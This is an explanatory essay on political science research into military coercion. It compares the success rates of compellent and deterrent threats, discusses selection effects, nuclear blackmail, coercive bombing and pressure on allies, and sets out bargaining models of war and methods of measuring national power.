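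The show-of-force result fits the idea that a signal is more convincing if it costs something to send, because a government that is bluffing has less reason to pay for a mobilisation. The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* reports that the United States was significantly more likely to succeed when it moved forces into a region from outside. Against weak opponents, ships and aircraft improved its chances, while ground troops reduced them. But governments may mobilise mainly when they care most about the outcome, and a target might notice their determination even without the troop movements.

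Democracies' threats do not seem to succeed more often than those of other states. In Sechser's data, their success rate is about two percentage points lower. Some theories predict a democratic advantage because elected leaders supposedly face higher *audience costs*, the political damage from making a public threat and then backing down, which should make their threats more believable.

An average over eight decades may also hide a decline. Dziubinski (2004), in *Compellence*, found that the success rate of compellence fell rapidly after the Second World War and stayed low until 2001, although states kept attempting it about as often as before. Dziubinski's explanations include the American policy of containment, the spread of norms against giving in, and how making threats affects the time leaders stay in office.

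The size of that decline is uncertain because Dziubinski worked from a general database of military disputes, many of which involved no demand. Sechser could match only 124 of its 1,881 disputes between 1918 and 2001 to a compellent threat. Even Dziubinski's opening example of success is ambiguous. In 1897 six great powers blockaded Greece to make it give up its attempt to annex Crete, but Greece withdrew its troops only after Turkey had defeated it on the mainland.

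### Deterrent threats, and a study of both

For comparison, Sechser cites two studies of extended deterrence. Paul Huth found that such threats worked about 59 per cent of the time, while Vesna Danilovic, using different data on great powers, found a success rate of 50 per cent. Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, also found that deterrence was more likely to succeed when the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory.

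Both rates are higher than 41.4 per cent, as Schelling would have expected. Sechser calls the comparison tentative.

Petersen (1986) examined both kinds of threat in a study of 135 conflicts and found that immediate deterrence was usually no easier than compellence. Sechser, however, cites the same study as evidence that deterrent threats are more likely to succeed. The two summaries may refer to different comparisons within the study.

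Sechser also criticises Petersen's data, which include 58 compellent episodes between 1848 and 1973. Petersen treated every war between states as a failed compellent threat, but some wars began without a demand, such as the 1973 attack on Israel by Egypt and Syria. This mistake makes compellence look harder than it was. If Petersen still found little difference between the two kinds of threat, correcting the mistake would strengthen his conclusion.

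Petersen also counted faits accomplis as compellent threats. He lists the Soviet Union as the state attempting compellence in the Cuban missile crisis, because it tried to change the status quo by installing missiles. How this choice affects his results is harder to predict, since some faits accomplis succeed and others fail.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

Huth's and Danilovic's figures leave out direct deterrence, which is usually more credible, so they may understate how well deterrence works in general. In Sechser's dataset, minor powers were the targets in 206 of the 242 pairs of challenger and target. A difference in success rates could therefore come from the states involved rather than the type of threat.

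Baldwin's point about autonomous probability also applies here. Some states that appear to have been deterred never meant to act, whereas Sechser knows of no case in his dataset where the target already meant to give up what the challenger demanded.

This problem could account for the whole gap between Huth's rate and Sechser's. Huth counted 34 successes in 58 crises. If the supposed attacker never intended to attack in half of those successes, those 17 crises did not test deterrence. That leaves 17 successes in 41 crises, or 41 per cent, the same rate as for compellence. Lebow and Stein accepted at most two successes in ten. Deterrence can therefore look easier than compellence, equally hard, or harder, depending on how many of the successes one accepts.

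Deciding when an episode ends is also difficult. In *Framing Compellent Strategies*, Treverton (2000) argues that compellence is usually a campaign with no single outcome. Saddam Hussein was forced out of Kuwait in 1991, but the United States was still trying to make him comply with other demands almost a decade later.

Long deterrent efforts raise the same question of how to count cases. Between 1974 and 1998 the United States tried to persuade India not to conduct another nuclear test, without considering military threats, but India tested again in 1998. A researcher who treated the effort as one case would record a failure, while one who counted each year separately would record more than twenty successes and one failure.

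### How selection changes the record

States choose when to make threats, and their opponents can give in before being threatened. These choices determine which cases enter a dataset and can distort its success rates. Fearon saw this kind of selection effect in the dispute over the deterrence cases.

Suppose a strong state wants a concession in each of 100 disputes. In 50 of them, the other government expects to lose a fight and concedes during ordinary talks. A dataset of threats will not include these cases because the state made no threat. The other 50 governments care more about the issue or doubt that the strong state will fight. The strong state threatens all 50, and 15 comply.

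A weak state also wants a concession in each of 100 disputes, but only 10 governments concede without a threat. Because the weak state cannot sustain many fights, it makes threats only in the 30 disputes where it has good reason to expect success, and drops the other 60. Of the 30 governments it threatens, 18 comply.

| | Strong state | Weak state |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 100 | 100 |
| Other side concedes before any threat | 50 | 10 |
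| State drops its demand | 0 | 60 |
| State makes a threat | 50 | 30 |
| Threat succeeds | 15 | 18 |
| Success rate in the dataset | 30% | 60% |
| Disputes in which the state gets its way | 65% | 28% |

The strong state got what it wanted more than twice as often as the weak state, but someone who saw only the threats would conclude that the weak state was twice as successful. These invented figures resemble Sechser's results, so selection could explain the poor record of strong challengers, though they are not evidence that it does.

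The example also shows that selection can raise or lower a success rate. The strong state's rate is low because the easiest targets have already conceded, while the weak state's rate is high because it never makes its least promising threats. Sechser's 41.4 per cent could therefore be higher or lower than the rate at which compellence would work across all disputes.

Selection affects deterrence too. *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as four decisions. A challenger, here meaning a state that might attack, decides whether to make a threat. The defender decides whether to respond, for instance by mobilising. The challenger then decides whether to carry out its threat, and the defender decides whether to fight. Backing down after a public threat is politically damaging, so less determined states tend to drop out along the way.

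A defender's warning can change a challenger's mind only if the challenger is unsure what the defender will do. If each side knew exactly how willing the other was to fight, a challenger that expected resistance would make a threat only if it was already prepared for war, so a warning would not stop it.

Suppose that 100 states consider attacking a country with a reliable ally. The alliance discourages 95 of them. The remaining five are very determined, and only one backs down when the ally issues a warning. Another 100 states consider attacking a country without an ally. Forty of them make threats, and 24 back down when an outside power unexpectedly warns them off. Warnings succeed 20 per cent of the time in the first group and 60 per cent in the second, but the alliance has reduced the number of attacks from 16 to four.

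Fearon tested the model on the same 58 crises that Huth and Russett had used. The results generally supported it, although one variable did not fit. Warnings failed more often when there had been signs before the crisis that the defender cared about the threatened state. They succeeded more often when the defender was militarily strong, but Fearon thinks this was partly because challengers avoided confronting strong defenders except over issues that those defenders seemed unlikely to care about.

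In a dispute that Fearon dates to 1903, Germany used gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts, after inquiries in Washington suggested the United States would not object. President Theodore Roosevelt then gathered a large fleet in the Caribbean and hinted that he might resist. Germany accepted arbitration, although it had little reason to be sure Roosevelt would go to war.

In July 1914, by contrast, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, apparently thought Russia was about as likely to fight as to back down, but still supported Austria's threat against Serbia. Russia's mobilisation convinced German leaders that Russia would fight, but did not stop them. They had already accepted that risk when they backed Austria.

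Signorino and Tarar (2006) built this kind of strategic choice into a statistical model of extended deterrence, which correctly predicted more than 93 per cent of crisis outcomes. They found that, for many factors, the chance of success did not steadily rise or fall as the factor increased. A factor that discourages some attackers may leave only very determined ones.

### Nuclear weapons

Sechser's data contain only six successful compellent threats by nuclear-armed states against states without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union made two, against France during the 1956 Suez crisis and against Czechoslovakia in 1968. The United States made the other four, against the Trujillo regime in the Dominican Republic in 1961 and against Haiti, Yugoslavia and Iraq in the 1990s. Only the Suez threat plausibly hinted at the use of nuclear weapons.

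Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, offer an explanation. Compellent threats are more likely to work if the challenger can seize what it wants by force, or can carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to conquest, and using them could bring sanctions, lasting hostility or military retaliation. Even after trying to account for selection, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear states' compellent threats were no more likely to succeed than those of other states. This finding is more cautious than the raw figures of 18 and 46 per cent, which might suggest that nuclear weapons make threats less effective.

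CNAS's *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* (2014) notes that the same January 2013 issue of *International Organization* included a study by Matthew Kroenig that seemed to point the other way. Kroenig looked at crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal had also concluded in 2009 that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises more often.

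Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether nuclear weapons help a state compel another, whereas Kroenig asked whether a larger arsenal helps a state win a crisis. A state can win a crisis by keeping what it already has, so nuclear weapons could help states win crises without helping them compel anyone.

The two sides also disagree about data. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig criticised Sechser and Fuhrmann for relying on a new, untested dataset. He preferred the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) data, which scholars had used for years. However, the ICB researchers had not set out to study coercive threats, and some of their cases involved no coercive demand, such as American aid to Greece and Turkey in 1947 and North Korea's invasion of South Korea in 1950. Sechser found compellent threats in only 117 of the 435 ICB crises between 1918 and 2001, even with generous matching.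 The ICB data may also miss threats that succeeded before a crisis developed.

In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, Beardsley asked whether some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings depended on arbitrary decisions about which state to call the challenger, using the Cuban missile crisis as an example. The crisis counts as an American success if the United States is the challenger, as in Sechser's dataset, but as a Soviet failure if the Soviet Union is the challenger, as in Petersen's data.

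The Cuban missile crisis also shows why the definition of a nuclear advantage matters. In his 2011 comparison, Sechser considers only whether each side had nuclear weapons, so he places the crisis among those without a nuclear advantage, although the American arsenal was much larger than the Soviet one. A researcher who compared arsenal sizes would count an American success as evidence that nuclear superiority helps.

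*Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) argues that both sides have drawn unwarranted conclusions, mainly because most studies do not adequately account for selection. A nuclear state's neighbours may give way before it threatens them, like the governments that conceded early to the strong state in the example. Statistical corrections can help, but they depend on assumptions about disputes missing from the data.

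The skeptics have the better evidence on explicit compellent threats, though it rests on few cases. Two more successes would have raised the nuclear states' success rate from 18 to 24 per cent. This evidence does not rule out that nuclear weapons win concessions without an explicit threat.

### Threats against allies

Most research on compellence concerns adversaries, but governments also pressure their allies. Treverton thought the United States had few ways to do this. In 1956 it threatened to undermine the pound to make Britain stop its military operation at Suez, but he thought this threat was possible only because it was technical and the episode ended quickly.

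A recent dispute over Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, has reopened the question of whether coercing allies works. President Trump said the United States needed to own the island and raised the possibility of taking it by military force or economic coercion. In September 2026 the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement that lets the American military expand its presence there. Deni (2026), in *Does Coercion Work as a Tool of Statecraft?*, suggests that the common view that coercing allies is ineffective and damaging may be wrong.

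Tabatabai and Drennan (2026) argued in February, in *Understanding Trump's Coercive Foreign Policy*, that such pressure had many drawbacks and few benefits because it weakened the trust that makes allies' commitments credible. In November, they warned in *The Greenland Test* that the United States might find itself increasingly alone in a crisis or war.

Greenland is weak evidence for either side so far. Trump wanted ownership and got more military access, which would be partial compliance in Sechser's scheme, not a success. Denmark might also have granted much of that access without a threat. But the damage that Tabatabai and Drennan fear may appear only when the United States next asks its allies for help, so a measure of compliance in 2026 would not include it.

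Military aid is a less dramatic way to influence partners. Miller (2026) writes in *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?* that attaching conditions to aid tends to be the most effective method. American officials often hesitate to attach conditions because a partner can threaten to turn to China, Russia or Iran. That threat can give a government leverage over Washington even if it relies on American weapons.

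Timing may matter too. The Debrief's *New Report Reveals Why the U.S. Can't End Its Allies' Wars* describes a study of American relations with partners in Ukraine, Israel, Yemen and Afghanistan, which found that American leverage consistently declined as the wars went on. Washington and its partners often started without agreeing on what victory would mean, and early success encouraged the partners to pursue more ambitious goals. This suggests conditions on aid are more useful if both governments agree on them at the start.

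### Coercion by bombing

The Hoover Institution's *Does Coercive Bombing Work?* explains that bombing to compel an enemy appeals especially to wealthy democracies that worry about casualties, because it seems to offer the benefits of winning a war without most of the losses.

Pape argues that bombing works better as denial than as punishment. Bombing meant to punish a country, for instance by striking its political and economic centres, rarely if ever makes its government give way. Attacks on its forces in the field work more often because they reduce its chance of holding what it is fighting for.

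NATO successfully coerced Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, but it is hard to tell which method worked. President Slobodan Milosevic gave way after months of air strikes. By then Russia had stopped supporting him, bombs had hit factories owned by his associates, and a renewed rebel offensive threatened to bring his army into the open, where NATO aircraft could attack it. NATO was also planning for a possible ground war. Treverton thought Milosevic's exact reasons were unknowable.

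More recent campaigns offer little support for the idea that heavier bombing brings compliance. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* finds that reported damage from Russian missiles and drones in Ukraine increased sharply between 2023 and early 2026. The damage was greatest near the front and in areas with important industry, energy facilities and ports. Some strikes reduced Ukraine's physical ability to fight, while others pressured civilians and the government. Even so, Ukraine was still fighting in early 2026.

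The American campaign against Iran has also fallen short as compellence. CEBRI's *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran* argues that the shift from deterrence to compellence increased the burden on the United States without making Iran comply. But a researcher's verdict could depend on when they assess the campaign. The interim memorandum of June 2026 might have looked like at least a partial success, but by early July Trump had declared the ceasefire "over", according to Small Wars Journal's *Destruction is Not Strategy* (2026).

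These cases do not show that coercive bombing always fails. According to Military Strategy Magazine, air power can be highly effective when its aim is limited. Governments may turn to bombing only after easier methods have failed, so such campaigns probably involve unusually stubborn targets.

### How strong is the claim that compelling is harder?

The success rates offer only modest support for the claim that compellence is harder than deterrence. Most published rates for deterrence are higher than Sechser's rate for compellence, but reclassifying a few crises could eliminate the gap, and Petersen's study found little difference. The comparison is even less certain because crisis datasets omit successful general deterrence, which would raise the success rate for deterrence, and concessions made before any threat, which would raise the rate for compellence.

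The case is stronger for the narrower claim that compelling is usually harder than deterring when the states, the object and the likelihood of compliance without a threat are the same. The argument is that, in compellence, the challenger has to act first and the target has to give way visibly. Treverton thinks the loss of face matters most when a government has publicly committed itself to the action it must abandon. This argument is based on how threats work and on individual cases, rather than on success rates.

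Even if compellence is harder than deterrence, targets in Sechser's data complied fully with about two in five compellent threats. He suggests that a better comparison would examine why states made each kind of threat and control for other differences between the cases. Researchers would also need to find demands that governments met before anyone threatened them, which are more likely to be recorded in diplomatic archives than in lists of crises.

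## How the existing division limits what threats can win

A strong state's compellent threats may also fail because the state already holds most of what it could expect to win in a war. Political scientists make this point with a model in which two states divide something valuable and either can fight for a larger share.

The model grew out of a puzzle about why governments fight. War takes lives and money, so two governments that foresee its likely result would both do better to agree on a similar division without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them. Lake and Wan (2025) call this approach the "new paradigm of war" and trace it to the economist Ronald Coase's conditions for efficient bargaining, which include perfect information and no transaction costs.

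### What each state could get by fighting

Suppose states A and B divide a territory worth 1. The letters *p* and *q* have new meanings here. A holds a share *q*, which leaves B with 1 − *q*, and *p* is the chance that A would win a war. The winner takes the whole territory. Whoever wins, fighting reduces A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*, in the same units as the territory. A's expected payoff from a war is therefore *p* − *a*, and B's is 1 − *p* − *b*.

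A can credibly threaten war only if it would rather fight than keep what it has:

*p* − *a* > *q*.

B can credibly threaten war only if 1 − *p* − *b* is greater than 1 − *q*, which is the same as

*q* > *p* + *b*.

If *q* lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, neither state can credibly threaten war to change the division. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) calls a state "dissatisfied" if it prefers war to the status quo and "satisfied" if it does not. At most one state can be dissatisfied, because *q* cannot be both below *p* − *a* and above *p* + *b*.

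The terms *a* and *b* measure the damage of war relative to the value of what the states are disputing, so they are large when the states care little about it. A war that kills a thousand soldiers does great damage relative to the value of a barren islet, but little relative to that of a rich province.

### One balance of power, three results

Suppose *p* is 0.7 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A then expects 0.6 from a war and B expects 0.2, so the division is stable if A holds between 0.6 and 0.8.

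| A holds | B holds | Who can compel? | Division afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | A, which would get 0.6 by fighting | 0.6, 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Neither | 0.7, 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | B, which would get 0.2 by fighting | 0.8, 0.2 |

The last column follows Powell's result that when both sides know all the numbers, the satisfied state gives up just enough to make war not worth fighting.

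In the bottom row, the weaker state compels the stronger one. B would lose a war seven times out of ten, but it has so little territory that fighting is still worth the risk. A expects only 0.6 from a war but can keep 0.8 by giving up a tenth of the territory.

A is equally strong in all three rows, so an index of military power would give it the same score each time. Its leverage for change comes from the gap between what it could expect from a war and what it already holds, and that gap cannot be determined from its power alone.

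The example also gives a reason compelling is harder than deterring, even for the same state with the same army. A can hold on to up to 0.8 of the territory, but if it starts with less, its threats can raise its share only to 0.6. The difference of 0.2 is the combined cost of war, *a* + *b*, and does not depend on loss aversion. It arises because only a state that wants to change the division must be willing to bear the cost of a war.

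Making war more costly therefore protects the existing division, whoever benefits from it. If war cost each side 0.3, the stable range would run from 0.4 to 1, and neither state could compel the other in any of the three rows. This fits the finding that nuclear weapons do little to help compellent threats succeed, although the model assumes that one side wins the war outright, which might not happen in a nuclear war.

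### When power and benefits do not match

Scholars have long argued about whether war is less likely when two states are equally strong or when one is much stronger. A stronger state can get its way without fighting, but it may also ask for more. Statistical results conflict. J. David Singer and two colleagues, for example, found that an even balance was safer in the nineteenth century but not in the twentieth.

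Powell argues that the risk of war depends on how far the distribution of power, *p*, differs from the distribution of benefits, *q*. War can occur in his model only because each state is unsure how costly the other would find it. In his main example, each thinks the other's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If *d* is the gap between *p* and *q*, the chance of war is *d* − *d*² when *d* is at most one half, and 25 per cent when it is larger.

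With *p* at 0.7, the chance of war is zero if A holds 0.7, and 16 per cent if A holds either 0.5 or 0.9. If A holds 0.5, it would rather fight than keep that share if war would cost it less than 0.2, and B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of this. If war would cost B less than 0.6, B does best to concede nothing and accept the risk. If war would cost B 0.8, B does best to offer A a share of 0.6, which halves the risk to 10 per cent. The average risk over all of B's possible costs is 16 per cent.

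The 25 per cent ceiling depends on the assumed range of costs. Powell's main result, which depends less on that assumption, is that war is least likely when the division of benefits matches the balance of power, as long as neither state is risk-seeking. Either an even or a lopsided balance is therefore safe if the territory is split in the same proportion.

Powell suggests that earlier studies disagreed partly because they did not account for *q*. That is plausible, but *q* is hard to measure. He found that, in the simplest case, using one existing measure of how much states value the status quo amounted to assuming an even split in every dispute.

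### States that do not want more

Both states in Powell's model would take more territory if they could get it for nothing, but some real states may not want more. Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, quotes Robert Jervis's complaint that theories built on power and the cost of war cannot explain why the United States did not conquer Canada in the past hundred years.

*Perfect Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour 2000) develops games in which states' satisfaction with the status quo can vary. A "Defender" prefers the status quo to every other outcome, while a "Challenger" would like to overturn it. One-sided deterrence involves a Defender and a Challenger. In mutual deterrence both states are Challengers, and each must deter the other. This definition of satisfaction is stricter than Powell's. When A holds 0.7, both states are satisfied in his sense, but if both still want more, their relationship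 is one of mutual deterrence.

The one-sided game has up to three steps. The Challenger makes a demand or leaves the status quo in place. If it makes a demand, the Defender concedes or resists. If the Defender resists, the Challenger backs down or fights. To solve the game, one works backwards from the last choice. The table gives numerical payoffs for three of Zagare's examples, with A as the Challenger and B as the Defender. Each pair shows the payoffs to A and B.

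| Situation | No demand | B concedes | A backs down | War | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A holds 0.5 and demands 0.85; backing down would cost A 0.05 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.45, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.2 | War |
| A holds 0.7 and demands 0.75; backing down would cost A 0.05 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.65, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.2 | A makes no demand |
| A holds 0.7 and demands 0.75; backing down would cost A 0.15 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.55, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.2 | B concedes |

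In the top row, B is fully prepared to fight but still cannot deter A, because A prefers war to the status quo. Zagare says such a threat lacks "capability", meaning that carrying it out would not leave the other side worse off than it is now. If A held 0.7, the same war would leave it worse off. A state's satisfaction with the status quo therefore helps determine which threats can deter it.

The bottom row shows an exception to the earlier conclusion that neither state can compel the other when A holds 0.7. If A drops a public demand, it keeps its 0.7 but loses prestige. If that loss is large enough, A would rather fight than back down. B can see this and gives up 0.05 to avoid a war that A did not originally want. A satisfied state can thus gain leverage by making it worse for itself to back down, provided the other side would rather concede than fight.

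Zagare argues that one-sided deterrence is easier to keep stable than mutual deterrence because only one state has to be dissuaded. He also thinks one-sided deterrence is more likely when power is uneven, especially if the dominant state is content. He therefore regards equal power as potentially less stable.

He cites as evidence a study by Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush of 2,536 settlements of conflicts between states from 1816 to 1992. They expected imposed settlements to create one-sided deterrence and negotiated ones to create mutual deterrence, and found that imposed settlements lasted longer. The result held after they controlled for relative strength and whether the conflict had ended decisively. But they inferred the states' satisfaction from the type of settlement rather than measuring it. Imposed settlements might also last because they match the balance of power more closely,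 as Powell's model would suggest.

### Private information

The stable range is easy to find in the model because everyone knows *p*, *a* and *b*. Real governments have to guess, and they have reasons to mislead each other. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. According to Fearon, the Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. Russia would not have believed them if they had boasted about their army, and explaining how they planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

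Conflicting estimates like these can eliminate the stable range. If A thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning and B thinks A's chance is only 50 per cent, A expects 0.8 from a war and B expects 0.4. No division can give both states that much, so both can be dissatisfied at once.

Uncertainty also makes bluffing possible. If A holds 0.65, it would not fight for more, since it expects only 0.6 from a war. But if B thinks a war might cost A as little as 0.02, which would raise A's expectation to 0.68, B may give up a little territory to be safe.

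Sechser shows in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that a stronger challenger demands more, which raises the risk of refusal, so its threats need not succeed more often. A challenger that thinks its target is determined demands less, which can make success more likely. In 1939, Soviet negotiators tried to find out how much Finland would concede by pointing at a map and asking, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns recognized the tactic and did not cooperate.

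### Punishment short of war

Sechser's model, like Fearon's and Powell's, treats military conflict as a single all-or-nothing war. Less damaging forms of pressure can make compellence possible inside the stable range. Suppose A holds 0.7 of the territory and can mount a blockade that would reduce A's payoff by 0.02 and B's by 0.06. B would rather give up 0.05 of the territory than endure the whole blockade, and A would gain overall if B conceded. B would not respond with war, because war is worth only 0.2 to it and conceding leaves it with 0.25. The threat still depends on B believing that A will sustain the blockade, and B may be able to hurt A in return at little loss to itself.

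### Seizing first

Which state must start the war affects the result even more. In Powell's model, any use of force to change the division leads directly to war. Fearon also analyses a version in which A takes territory and B must decide whether to start a war to get it back. If A holds 0.7, it can seize another 0.1, because B is left with 0.2 and would get no more by fighting. B could also seize 0.1 from A if it moved first. Neither state can compel the other at 0.7, but either can gain from a fait accompli. This may help explain why Altman found many more territorial gains by seizure than by public threat.

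If striking first also improves a state's chance of winning, the stable range shrinks. Suppose A would win 80 per cent of the time if it attacked first and 60 per cent if B did. A would then expect 0.7 from attacking first, and B would expect 0.3 from doing so, so the only stable division is the one that gives A exactly 0.7. If attacking first gave any larger advantage, no division would be stable.

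### Power that changes

The balance of power can shift during a crisis. Slantchev points out in *Military Threats* that mobilising troops sends a signal and also improves a state's chances in a war. If A holds 0.65 and mobilisation raises *p* from 0.7 to 0.8, A's expected gain from war rises from 0.6 to 0.7, and a threat that was empty becomes credible. But mobilising is expensive, and B can mobilise too.

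Slower shifts can cause a war over a division that looks stable. Suppose A holds 0.3 of the territory and has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war now, but will soon have a 70 per cent chance. Both states are satisfied on today's figures, but once A is stronger it could push B down to 0.2 by seizing territory. Suppose also that B gives the present a weight of one tenth and the future the rest. Even if A gave B the whole territory in the meantime, B would average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, whereas it would expect 0.6 from fighting now. B attacks because A cannot commit itself to being moderate later. Fearon stresses that the declining state in such a case fights to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, even if it does not fear a future attack.

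Fearon (1997) notes in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* that a concession can shift the balance of power when the territory given up adds to a state's military strength. In the earlier case, A holds 0.5 and can compel B to give up 0.1. If every 0.1 of territory raises A's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, then after the first concession A can credibly demand another 0.1, and then another, until it holds 0.9 and is certain to win any war. That leaves B with 0.1. B could have expected 0.2 from fighting at the start, so it has reason to refuse the first demand.

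## Measuring power to preserve and power to change

In the bargaining model, how much a state can demand depends on what it already holds and on its chance of winning a war. Most published rankings of national power leave out the first factor and add up resources that a state could use in a contest, such as soldiers, steel and money. Power can also mean influence, or how much a state changes what others do. Influence is closer to what governments care about, but it is hard to measure, especially when a state uses it to keep things as they are.

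### Counting resources

Researchers most often measure power with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which comes from Correlates of War, a long-running project that collects data on wars. The current version, *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022. The index averages a state's share of six world totals: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A state with 10 per cent of the world's soldiers, 4 per cent of its military spending and 1 per cent of each of the other four totals would score 0.03.

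One bad figure can distort a score. An earlier release listed Russia as having about 15 million soldiers in 2000 because someone had mistyped a figure of about one million. Correcting the error cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

Averaging shares also causes errors when states join or leave the comparison, as *Measuring national power* (2004) shows mathematically. Suppose there were only two components, steel and soldiers. State A makes 60 per cent of the steel and has 20 per cent of the soldiers, so it scores 0.4. State B has the rest and scores 0.6. Then a third state joins that makes no steel but has three times as many soldiers as A and B together. A's score falls to 0.325 and B's to 0.3, so A overtakes B even though neither state's steel output or number of soldiers has changed.

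CINC measures size much better than sophistication. Lind (2024) points out that on this index the Soviet Union overtook the United States in the 1970s, just as it was falling behind technologically, and India ranked third in the world in 2007, far ahead of France, Germany and Britain. Few experts would accept either result. The index also leaves out nuclear weapons.

Newer measures are meant to correct for poverty. The political scientist Michael Beckley multiplies a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per person. Another measure, surplus domestic product, subtracts what the population needs for bare subsistence. If two countries each have a GDP of $2 trillion, but one has a billion people and the other has 50 million, Beckley's measure rates the less populous country as 20 times as powerful. If subsistence takes $1,000 per person, surplus domestic product rates it as only about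 twice as powerful. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter on conflict data, notes that measures of this kind correlate strongly but can still give very different results for a particular pair of countries.

Lind tested several measures against a list of great powers from 1820 to 1990 on which scholars largely agree. GDP and Beckley's measure separated the great powers from other states fairly well, while GDP per person did not. The middle half of the great powers had GDPs between 17 and 45 per cent of the leading state's. The Soviet Union kept up its rivalry with the United States for decades although its GDP peaked at about 44 per cent of America's. Lind concludes that China does not need to catch up with the United States to compete with it. The test compares the measures with scholars' judgements about which states were great powers, not with whether those states got their way.

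The same chapter describes work by Carroll and Kenkel that comes closer to the bargaining model. They use the CINC components to predict which of two countries would win a military dispute. This prediction estimates *p* in the model but leaves out how the two countries currently divide whatever is in dispute.

Some indices also score strategy. Baldwin criticised a formula by Ray Cline, a former CIA deputy director, that multiplied a country's material resources by the sum of its strategic purpose and its national will. Cline's formula gave the Soviet Union 67.5 units of power and the United States 35. One reason was that he gave high marks for strategy to countries with clear plans for expansion, which put countries satisfied with what they had at a disadvantage. The Soviet Union got 0.8 for strategy and the United States 0.3.

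Governments also keep their own scores of national power. Chinese officials speak of "comprehensive national power", and the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Conceptions of Comprehensive National Power* quotes a vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, telling a meeting in August 2025 that it had "leapt to a new stage". Kitchen (2026) warns in *Methods of National Power Analysis* that a government that watches a score may start pursuing it for its own sake. Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to power. Nigeria's official GDP figure rose by 89 per cent overnight in 2014 because statisticians had revised how they calculated it.

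### Power as a change in what others do

Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), defined power as getting someone to do what he would not otherwise do. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but they would have done so anyway, so he has no power over them. A policeman who makes drivers turn when they would have gone straight does have power over them.

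Dahl measured the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Here *p*₁ is the chance that the target does what the influencer wants after an attempt to influence it, and *p*₂ is the chance without one (its autonomous probability). If a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99 per cent chance once his teacher threatens to fail him, the teacher's power over the student's reading (*M*) is 0.98. *M* can also be negative. If a son would have stayed at home but goes swimming because his father tells him to mow the lawn, the father has what Dahl called negative power. A state also has negative power when its threat makes a government less likely to comply.

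A state can therefore have more influence when it fails than when it succeeds. In an example from Baldwin's 1971 article, one state raises the chance of compliance from 0.1 to 0.9 but fails, while another raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 and succeeds. The first has had eight times as much influence. Baldwin thought that states tend to look more powerful than they are because they so often use their influence to deter, and deterrence usually resembles the second case, in which compliance was already likely.

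Baldwin also borrowed an idea from the economist John Harsanyi, who measured power partly by how much a state can make its target lose by refusing its demands. In 1971, two years before American troops left Vietnam, Baldwin observed that North Vietnam might be unable to make the Americans leave but could certainly make them lose more by staying.

Dahl did not think that all of an actor's power could be measured on a single scale. For example, he could get ten students to take an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought no one could say whether he or the police had more power unless they were willing to treat the two relationships as comparable.

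Baldwin argued that a claim about power in international politics should specify, or at least imply, who is influencing whom to do what. Whether a state has enough resources depends on what it is trying to do, just as an architect cannot tell whether he has enough materials until he knows whether he is building a birdhouse or a cathedral. When a strong state fails, people tend to blame its leaders' lack of skill or will. Baldwin thought the cause was more often that the state's resources did not suit the task.

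Baldwin accepted that money, information and a reputation for credible threats are useful in most situations, so a general index has some value. But no political resource can be exchanged for others as easily as money can. Kitchen similarly recommends assessing power separately for each issue, and adding resources together only where one can substitute for another.

### Reading a quiet border

Dahl's definition requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, this comparison is almost impossible to observe when one country influences another. Compellence at least leaves a visible change to explain, but when deterrence succeeds, the forbidden act never takes place, and there may have been no crisis or even a specific threat.

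HCSS's *Dancing in the Dark* (2023) compares the problem of measuring deterrence to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog does not bark in the night. Holmes could draw a conclusion from the silence because he knew the dog would have barked at a stranger, but someone studying a quiet border seldom knows what the neighbour would have done without the threat.

Suppose the neighbour belongs to one of three types. If it wants to attack and nothing deters it, the chance of an attack each year is 20 per cent. If it wants to attack but the threat deters it, or if it has no wish to attack, the chance is 1 per cent. Ten quiet years have a probability of about 11 per cent with the first type and 90 per cent with either of the others. They are therefore good evidence against the first type, but neither they nor another ten quiet years would help show whether the neighbour is deterred or uninterested.

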